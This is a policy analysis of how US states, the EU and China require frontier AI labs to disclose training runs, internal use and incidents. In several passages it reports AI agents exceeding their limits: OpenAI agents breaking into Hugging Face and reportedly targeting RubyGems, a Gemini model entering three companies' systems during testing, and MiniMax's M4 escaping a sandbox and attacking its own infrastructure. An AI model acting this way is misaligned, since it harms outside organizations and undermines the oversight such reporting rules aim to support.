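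The most obvious departure is a register of developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in the state without filing a disclosure statement. They must renew the statement every two years, and sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes owner. The state will publish a list of companies that have filed, so officials elsewhere will at least know which companies accept that they are covered.

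The statement gives the company's names and addresses and three people whom officials can contact. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more. Many will have no such owner, so an official would learn more from their securities filings. A company that fails to file, or files false information and does not correct it, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. The penalty is trivial for a company of this size, but the ban on operating in the state without a statement is more serious.

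These filings go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's Department of Financial Services. DIGIT opened its online portal on November 10, 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). The developers pay DIGIT's costs of administering the law, in shares that the department sets. This funding should make it easier for DIGIT to hire people who can read the filings.

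New York gives a developer 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the company determines that one has occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, which leaves a company more room to argue that it was still investigating. Because the two states define an incident identically, New York will hear about the same small set of events sooner. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

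New York's rules for internal-use summaries also differ slightly. Companies must submit them every three months unless DIGIT agrees to another schedule. DIGIT may share the summaries and incident reports with other government bodies. Narayan suggests that states share these confidential reports securely through an existing platform for financial regulators. If they did, an official in a state with no AI law could read what a lab told New York.

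Both kinds of document are exempt from New York's public records law. But the exemption for the summaries refers to section 1421 of the statute, while the duty to send them is in section 1422. This looks like a drafting error, and a court would probably read it as one, but someone seeking the summaries might argue that the exemption doesn't cover them.

DIGIT can also make rules that require more reporting, such as further information after an incident. This may be the most important difference from California, because DIGIT could use such rules to require some of the information the statute omits. But the RAISE Act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A lab that kept a model only in its California offices and in data centers outside New York could argue that it doesn't have to tell New York anything about it.

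### What Illinois adds

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says it is modeled in significant part on the California and New York laws. The Illinois law's best-known addition is an annual audit by an outside firm, starting in 2028.

From January 1, 2027, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file a disclosure statement like New York's, but to renew it every year. They file it with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which also receives the internal-use summaries. Incident reports go within 72 hours to both the agency and the state's attorney general, who can sue.

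Illinois does not require companies to publish a framework until 2028. During 2027 the agency will receive summaries of internal risk without an Illinois framework to compare them to, but it can use the frameworks that companies publish for California. Illinois also wants the risk summaries in release reports to be machine-readable, which would help an analyst compare many models.

| Item | State | Deadline | Recipient | Secrecy |
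|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure statement | New York | Before operating in the state from January 1, 2027; renewed every two years | DIGIT | State publishes the names of filers |
| Disclosure statement | Illinois | Before operating in the state from January 1, 2027; renewed every year | Emergency management agency | State publishes the names of filers |
| Safety framework | California, New York | In force whenever the law covers the company; material changes within 30 days | The public | Company may redact |
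| Safety framework | Illinois | From January 1, 2028; material changes within 30 days | The public | Company may redact |
| Transparency report | All three | At or before release | The public | Company may redact |
| Internal-use summary | California | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company sets | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from records requests; staff with a need to know |
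| Internal-use summary | New York | Every three months, or another schedule DIGIT agrees to | DIGIT | Exempt from records requests; may go to other government bodies |
| Internal-use summary | Illinois | Every three months, or another schedule the agency agrees to | Emergency management agency | Exempt from records requests; staff with a need to know |
| Incident report | California | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt from records requests; may go to other government bodies |
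| Incident report | New York | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | DIGIT | Exempt from records requests; may go to other government bodies |
| Incident report | Illinois | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Exempt from records requests; may go to other government bodies |
| Notice of imminent danger | All three | 24 hours from discovery | Police or another suitable authority | Depends on that authority's rules |

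Each state must also produce an annual report with anonymized and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. California's duty starts on January 1, 2027, and New York's on January 1, 2028. Illinois must produce its first report by January 1, 2029.

### California's first year

Outsiders know much more about the published documents than about the confidential ones. The big labs had begun to publish safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53 required them, as the Legislature noted in the law's findings. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for the law in December 2025.

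The first disputes have been over whether companies follow their frameworks. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing for its latest models, including assessments of "loss of control" dangers. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group thinks this may violate SB 53. Outsiders could raise the question because both the commitment and the release documents were public, but nobody outside the state government can make the same comparison for an internal-use summary.

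The number of incident reports and summaries California has received is not public. Cal OES's page on SB 53, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, directs companies to a secure portal for both, but does not list how many of either have arrived or how many staff read them. The page belongs to Cal OES's Cybersecurity Integration Center, so the first readers may be cybersecurity specialists. SB 53 does not require Cal OES to employ anyone who can judge a lab's assessment of, for example, biological weapons risk.

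The first official figures should appear in the Office's 2027 report. The definition of an incident is so narrow that the total may well be zero, even if the labs had safety problems that year. The report does not have to mention internal-use summaries. A legislator who wants to know whether the system works could ask the Office which companies filed summaries each quarter, how long the summaries were, and who read them. The answers would reveal little about any company's technology.

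California may learn more about OpenAI's July accident from a lawsuit than from any SB 53 filing. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in November 2026 over safeguards he says it lacked (LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026)), and a lawsuit can force a company to produce internal records.

### Federal efforts to override the state laws

The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In a December executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, according to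 the law firm Jones Walker.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress can override a state law, as can a federal agency if Congress has given it that power, and a court can strike the law down. By early November 2026, Congress had not passed a statute to replace the state reporting laws. New York opened its register that month, so it evidently expects its law to take effect on time.

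Federal legislation could still change what the states receive. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the main elements of these laws, and of similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, are inspiring a possible federal bill. Some advocates of regulation would want more than a national copy of California's law, SB 53. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". For an official who wants information, the worst outcome would be a federal law that canceled the state duties without replacing them, because the internal-use summaries would stop.

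The three states also chose to let companies follow certain federal rules in place of state ones. California's Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and a company can then follow the federal standard instead. That standard does not have to require reports to California, so the Office might stop receiving incident reports, although the company would still owe it internal-use summaries. New York has a similar provision but requires that the state receive a copy of every federal report at the same time. In Illinois, the federal standard must also require comparable outside audits. A company that meets it counts as complying with the whole state law, so its internal-use summaries to Illinois could also end.

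Even without a new federal rule, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a frontier developer and a federal agency. If such a contract barred a lab from disclosing certain work, California might never receive a filing about it, and the Office might not know that anything was missing.

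## What the European Commission can ask of labs

European law can require a lab to tell a government about a training run before it begins, which no American federal or state rule now does. The EU AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in Europe, wherever it is based. The Act's requirements for these companies took effect on August 2, 2025. A year later the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce them through its AI Office. For models that were on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

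The digital omnibus, a package of amendments, changed several of the Act's dates in 2026, but not these. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, reports that the amendments postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. They also banned systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. None of the changes in the article affects what a frontier developer must tell the Commission.

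### Notice of a training run

The Act has two tiers of duties. According to the law firm Steptoe, the AI Office counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The developer must keep technical documentation, which the AI Office can ask to see. The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning roughly that they are at least as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model whose training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. A company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

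*Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". The second trigger is more valuable. It relies on companies planning their computing in advance, as explained in recital 112, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission expects developers to estimate the total computing before the main pre-training run starts. If a company estimated in March that a run starting in May would meet the threshold, it would therefore have to notify the Commission in March or early April.

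Even a company that waited until the run crossed the threshold would have to give notice fairly early. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, working at 40% of its theoretical speed, passes 10^25 operations in about three days. The notice would be due two weeks later, around day 17 of a run that might last three months. This is probably the earliest legally required notice any government gets about a new frontier model.

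The notice only has to contain the information that shows the model meets the threshold, presumably the compute estimate. Article 52 does not require the company to say where it will train the model, what it hopes the model will be able to do, or who will use the model. Nearly every frontier model now exceeds the threshold of 10^25 operations, so the notice is most useful if it gives a figure that officials can compare with the company's earlier runs.

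A company might also argue that it has nothing to notify yet. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Read literally, this would exclude every model still in training and make the second trigger almost pointless, because a model ready for release has already finished training. The argument is therefore weak for a model the company plans to sell in Europe, but stronger for one it plans to keep internal.

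The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secret protection. An official elsewhere could reasonably ask the Commission just for the number of notices it has received and the number that arrived before training ended.

### The Code of Practice and who has signed it

Article 55, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, summarizes it, also requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against attack. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. The detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

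A company that signs the Code can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code's measures. One that does not sign has the same legal duties, but it must show in some other way that it meets them, and it can expect more questions from the AI Office.

By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it, and no major Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories. Most of the deadlines below come from the Code and not from the Act, so an official needs the current list to work out what a company owes the AI Office, and by when.

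The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) begins by requiring companies to write a framework, as the American state laws do. A company must complete it within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. Within five business days of completing it, the company must give the AI Office the full text, without the redactions that California allows.

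The framework must define levels of risk and the safeguards each level requires. It must also include the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level it has reached so far. An official could use these estimates to plan if, for example, a lab expects to have a model within a year that can give serious help with biological weapons. But the company may overestimate or underestimate its own progress.

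The company must state which attackers its security is intended to keep out and take measures to match. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organization that analyzed the Code, notes that these measures include protecting the weights of unreleased models and guarding against insiders. A company is exempt if anyone can already download a more capable model.

### What a model report contains

The most informative document under the Code is the Safety and Security Model Report, which the company must give the AI Office by the time it puts a model on the market. The report overlaps with the system card, which the company writes for the public and whose contents it mostly chooses. But the company must cover a required list of topics in the report, and the AI Office can ask for more information.

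A system card usually gives scores and a few selected examples, but the model report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can request more. Officials can then see whether a model failed a task because it lacked the ability or because the test was set up badly. The report must also include any reports by outside evaluators and explain what access and resources they had.

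The company must also justify its decision to release the model by explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, how much margin for error it has left, and what would make the justification fail. It must describe how it reached the decision and whether anyone outside the company had a say in it. If the company later released a stronger version on the same reasoning, an official could use the stated failure conditions to check whether the justification still held.

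Two items concern activity that outsiders rarely see. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out that the company must describe how it has used the model, including "in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". The company must also describe the techniques and resources it plans to use to develop the model further over the next six months, including its use of other AI systems. The Code generally requires an update at least every six months for the company's most capable model on the market, so the AI Office should always have a fairly recent outline of the company's development plans. The six-month horizon is about the same as in the reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 but never finalized.

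These descriptions need only be "high-level", and a lab could probably satisfy the requirement with a paragraph that reveals little. The report also arrives late for anyone interested in internal use. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before its release, and that METR estimated the internal frontier was about two months ahead of the public one on average in early 2026. The AI Office would get its first full description of such a model at the end of that period. It could come even later, because the Code lets a company acting in good faith send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days afterwards.

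The public gets at most a summary of the framework and the model report, with sensitive parts removed. The Code does not guarantee a copy of either document to national governments, inside or outside the EU.

### Incident deadlines

The Act requires a developer to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code turns this into fixed deadlines, which depend on the harm.

| What the incident led to | First report due |
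|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The period starts when the company knows that its model was involved or reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The company must then send an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that tracks the Act. The reports must cover the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it and the root cause. The Commission has published a template for them (MLex, *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*).

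The Code is broader than California's SB 53 in that labs must report a theft of model weights within five days even if nobody gets hurt. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the reporting duty also applies across a model's whole lifecycle, so an accident during development can be reportable.

The position is less clear for a company that has not signed. The Act's own definition of a serious incident lists death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights law, but does not mention hacking. If an AI agent broke into another company and read its files without damaging anything, a non-signatory could argue that nothing on the list had happened.

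OpenAI has signed the Code, but its record in 2026 is mixed. It reported the July break-in at Hugging Face to the AI Office. However, 高 reports that Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through it, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from "a corporate blog post". Both accounts can be true. OpenAI announced the cause a day after finding it, and the Code's deadline is five days, so its report could have been on time and still reached officials after they had read the news.

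Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* covers two other incidents on which OpenAI filed no formal report. Independent security researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, in May 2026. The researchers said the agents had tried, among other things, to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted attack. In the other incident, OpenAI's agents turned a German-language website into an improvised message board. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI.

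Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly, which is consistent with OpenAI reporting the worst case and leaving out the two milder ones. The omissions may well have been lawful. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The lack of an incident report is therefore only weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

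### Models that never leave the company

It is unclear whether the Act covers an unreleased model, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face agents, because the Act never explicitly mentions internal deployment. Coverage depends largely on what counts as placing a model on the market.

The Act treats models and systems differently. A system is a tool built around one or more models, such as a coding agent with access to files and a network. The Act applies to a system when a company places it on the market or puts it into service, and putting into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". For a general-purpose model, the Act mentions only placing on the market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays.

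A lab that lets only its own researchers use a model has not placed it on any market, in the ordinary meaning of those words. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, takes this narrow view. The Act's definition of a model supports it by excluding research and prototyping, as does recital 97, which says the obligations should apply once a model is on the market.

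Recital 97 also supports the other side. Recitals explain the purpose of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret it, although they cannot create duties on their own. This one exempts a company's own model used for "purely internal processes", but only if those processes are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. It also treats a model as placed on the market once the company builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service.

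Pistillo finds this last point the most persuasive argument for coverage. To write code or run experiments inside a lab, a model needs tools, permissions and computing resources, and once it has them it is part of a system. If staff in the EU use that system, the company has put it into service there, so by the recital's logic the model counts as placed on the market and its developer must meet all the obligations for models. Pistillo adds that it would be odd for the Act to cover an internal system but not the powerful model inside it.

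A second argument for coverage relies on a broad reading of "commercial activity". EU guidance on product rules describes it as supplying goods "in a business related context", and a 2023 regulation on deforestation includes goods for use in a trader's own business. By analogy, a lab that gives its staff a model to use is supplying it commercially. The Commission's 2025 guidelines list a model used for internal processes as an example of placing on the market. But as Pistillo concedes, this reading would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service, and a court would probably ask why the Act has two terms.

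Companies can also rely on two exceptions. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo concludes that Article 2(6) covers only models built specifically for research, and that Article 2(8) covers work before internal deployment begins.

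If that is right, much depends on the word "solely". A lab would struggle to use the exception for a model that hundreds of engineers, lawyers and recruiters use every day, particularly if the model writes the code for the company's products. A model that one small team used only to design its successor would fit the exception much better, even though a government would most want to know about that model.

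Geography may matter as much as the definitions. If an American lab gives staff in Dublin or Paris access to an internal model, it is arguably using the model in the EU. The Act also covers systems abroad whose output is used in the EU, which might include research results sent to a European office. But if a lab kept a model and all its output in California, the Act might not apply even on the broad reading.

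The Code does not settle the dispute. It counts the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, and a signatory has to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But a signatory has to submit a model report only when it places a model on the market. So the AI Office should eventually learn how a lab used a model before selling it, but a model the lab never sells may not appear in any report unless the broad reading prevails.

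### The first months of enforcement

On August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers began, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

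Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission's safety requests covered how labs stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor a model's use once it is public. The Commission did not send these requests to every developer, because it had already been in close contact with some. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Companies have to answer formal requests, and the Commission can eventually fine those that do not.

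By October, the Commission's requests had reached the legal gray area. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that hacked outside organizations. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. Among other things, the office wants to know whether the labs run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

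Lawyers quoted in the coverage say that the research exemption puts such testing beyond the Act. The Commission could reply that Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions", and that the agents did end up in the real world. But the labs had planned simulated tests, and an accidental escape probably does not turn a simulated test into a real-world one. Even if the exemption applies, the Commission may still be able to learn a good deal, because both companies sell other models in Europe and must keep those secure. It can ask how they contain and protect their models, and much of the answer will probably apply to unreleased ones too. If a company refused to answer on the ground that the Act did not apply, the dispute could end up in the EU's courts.

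Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on September 11 that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict or even recall models in extreme cases. But the Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A week later, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a security test, and legal experts were again asking how far the Commission's powers extended (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

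The AI Office may be limited more by how many people it has to read labs' submissions than by its legal powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Earlier in the year, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. They have to read frameworks, model reports, half-yearly updates and incident reports, follow up requests, and prepare their own tests. If 165 models pass 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, as one projection suggests, there will be about four models for each of those 40 people.

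A Scientific Panel of outside experts gives the Office some help. Its members sign a declaration of confidentiality, and the panel can formally alert the Office to a model it considers dangerous. According to the European Commission's page on the panel, it held a special meeting on October 9 on loss of control, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. Self-improving AI largely concerns what labs do with models they have not released, so the panel will have to rely mostly on what the companies choose to tell it, unless the Commission can establish that the Act covers such models.

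## What China's government requires of Chinese labs

Chinese companies must submit an AI service for official review before they open it to the public, which neither the EU AI Act nor the American state laws require. But as in Europe, the main duties depend on what a company offers to others. The rules for generative AI do not require a lab to announce a training run, and they do not cover models that a company uses only for its own work. Officials also have less formal ways to learn what a lab is doing, but there is much less evidence about them.

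### Filing before launch

The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content. In July 2023, the CAC and six other government bodies issued rules covering chatbots and image generators, which AGORA has translated as the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Article 17 requires a company to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm if its service could shape public opinion or mobilize people, as almost any general chatbot could.

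For the algorithm filing, the company gives CAC its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use and a self-assessment within ten working days of launch. The review of a generative AI service requires much more, and in practice the company must pass it before launch. The company applies through CAC's local office and submits its security assessment, its rules for labeling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.

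CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a translation of the technical document behind the assessment, gives a good idea of what officials look for. The company must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand and find at least 96% of them acceptable. It also needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must pass. An item fails if it contains any of 31 listed risks, such as subversion, discrimination or theft of trade secrets. The document mentions AI that copies itself or helps someone make biological weapons, but sets no test for either. It also requires a security assessment of the supply chain for the model's hardware and software, so a filing may show which chips a company relies on. A national standard with a similar outline replaced this document in November 2025.

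The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that, besides reviewing paperwork, CAC officials were testing models from Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Moonshot, mostly for their answers on politically sensitive subjects. Article 19 of the 2023 rules also lets regulators inspect a service. The company must then explain the source and amount of its training data and how the algorithm works, and give technical help. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power.

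A company that builds an app on another company's approved model has the lighter duty of registering with the local office. By October 31, 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered 955 apps, according to a notice from the regulator 国家网信办, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Apps already online must display the name of the model and its filing or registration number, so anyone can check a product against the public lists. Apple now has a page where developers can submit compliance declarations for generative AI apps in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). Lawfare describes the filing as a condition of survival in the Chinese market, so a lab with a public product has a strong reason to cooperate.

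The filings are less useful for following a frontier model over time. Labs update their models often, but only one service changed its filed information in September and October 2026. A filing from last year may describe a model that the company has since replaced.

Companies must also label AI-generated content. Detailed rules in force since September 2025 require a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the company that provided the service. Regulators can use the hidden label to trace a fake video to its source, but they learn nothing from it about the lab's research. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that CAC has enforced the rules with penalties for the video-editing app Jianying and the image generator Jimeng, both ByteDance products.

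### The Cybersecurity Law and planned standards

An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on January 1, 2026, with higher fines and a new Article 20 on AI, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). The article commits the state to supporting algorithm research and building infrastructure, as the law firm HSF Kramer explains, and to improving ethical rules and risk monitoring. It does not require labs to report anything. Caixin Global's *China amends Cybersecurity Law to add first ever AI clause* (2025) interprets the amendment as part of a shift away from a single comprehensive AI law, which has stalled.

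China may impose stronger duties on its labs. In September 2026 CAC published a third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which Mills says extends to AI agents and open-source models. Earlier versions were guidance without penalties. Officials are also preparing safety standards that would apply from development through deployment, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), but had not given a date for them by early November. If these standards require companies to report on development, they could cover models that the current filings do not.

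### Registering exports of AI technology

A newer duty applies when technology leaves China. On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export China would ban or restrict, 23 of them in AI (商务部, 2026). The public could comment on the list until November 15, but a temporary registration duty applied at once. A company must register before it sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. It must identify the recipient, the destination, the technology, its purpose and the expected price. The Ministry of Commerce said it wanted to learn about demand for exports and prevent risks, the state broadcaster reported (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026).

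The draft restricts the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests: it took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), or ranks in the world's top ten for ability. The magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026) gives examples of models that meet them. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. The draft also covers agent technology, including systems in which at least 60 agents work together to a set standard.

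The exemptions are wide. A Chinese lab can serve foreign customers through an app, a website or a programming interface (API) without exporting technology in the ministry's sense, according to the Xinhua news agency's (新华网) version of the ministry's answers, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Installing a restricted model on servers abroad does count as an export. Already open models fall outside the list, and future open releases would get automatic licenses, according to the business magazine Caixin (财新网) in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026).

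Even so, the ministry now learns of some models before the public does. On October 23 the start-up MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered several models for open release and overseas licensing, including some it had not yet released (钛媒体's *MINIMAX：完成近期已发布及预期将发布模型的商务部技术出口登记手续*). DeepSeek also completed the procedure. The ministry's announcement and MiniMax's notice both describe the procedure as a registration, although AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) reported it as state approval. Registration is not evidence that officials tested the models.

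### Models that stay inside the company

Each of the main filing duties depends on a company providing something to others.

| Duty | What triggers it | When | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | A public service that could shape opinion | Within ten working days of launch | Type of algorithm, field of use, self-assessment |
| Generative AI filing | The same kind of service, using the company's own model | Before launch | Security assessment, data-labeling rules, blocked keywords, test questions |
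| App registration | A public app that calls a filed model | Before launch | Details of the app and the model it uses |
| Technology export registration | Transfer, licensing or foreign control of a listed technology | Before the export | Recipient, destination, purpose, expected price |

Article 2 of the 2023 rules exempts companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. If Alibaba trained a model far stronger than anything on sale and gave it only to its own engineers, the rules would not require a filing, however long the engineers used it. The export list would not apply either, as long as the technology stayed in China under Chinese control.

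The CAC could still find out about such a model indirectly. If Alibaba trained a public model on text written by an internal model, an inspector should learn that the internal model existed, but only if they asked where the training data came from. Article 19 covers inspections of services, so Alibaba might argue that questions about unreleased research are outside its scope.

Other rules apply to the research itself. Since December 2023, companies doing ethically sensitive AI research have had to set up an ethics committee and register it on a government platform. They must also register certain high-risk projects, including developing models that can mobilize public opinion. Officials could therefore learn of a project before launch, but the high-risk category is vague and might not include a model for writing code or designing chips.

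Accidents may also trigger a report. Since November 2025, companies have had to notify the authorities of serious network incidents, usually within four hours. This rule might have applied to an incident involving MiniMax's M4, a model with 2.7 trillion parameters. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that M4 escaped a sandbox (an isolated test environment) during testing and training and attacked the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax strengthened its defenses and disclosed the behavior when it announced the model. It is not public whether the company had told the government earlier, and an attack that did little damage might not have been serious enough to report.

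MiniMax also removed some of M4's abilities from the public version and offered them to a few approved Chinese research institutions. If any of these institutions belong to the state, government researchers could study abilities that ordinary users can't access. In early December, DeepSeek published its own policy on systemic risk, which sets stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models.

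### Party committees, investors and other informal routes

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party organization in any company with at least three Party members, and China's Company Law requires companies to support the organization's activities. Alibaba has had a Party committee for many years. These facts are documented, but the claim that the committee tells officials about training runs is an inference. Its members may hear about projects in their ordinary jobs and could tell officials, but the law gives a Party secretary no specific right to read test results or inspect a model.

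State investors can get information more directly when they have a seat on the board. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. A director can normally ask for accounts and plans, though the plans for a new model may belong to a different subsidiary. City governments have invested in Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, and investors of that size usually receive regular financial reports. When DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, its money came from its founder's hedge fund, so the state had no obvious way to get information as a shareholder.

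Officials also learn from meetings. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (Reuters in The Straits Times, 2026) cites three unnamed people who say the Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on their best models, including unreleased ones. The ministry has confirmed that it consulted major companies on the export list. Lawyers who took part told a social media account linked to the state broadcaster that officials kept adjusting the technical criteria to match the industry's progress (玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, 2026). Officials must have learned something about the labs' capabilities to do that, but the companies could choose what to tell them.

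Travel controls give officials a list of important people at AI companies. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) describes new rules that let the authorities stop engineers and founders from leaving the country. Bloomberg's unnamed sources say that travel limits on AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek began early in 2026, and that the spouses and children of some executives now need permission too (InternetUA, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям*, 2026). A request for permission would show who wants to travel, where and when. Nothing in these reports suggests that researchers must also describe their unpublished work.

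Local governments run or finance many computing centers, and some subsidize companies that rent time in them. A center's operator could normally estimate the size of a customer's training run, but might not know what the customer was training. Alibaba and ByteDance have their own data centers, so officials probably learn more this way about smaller labs.

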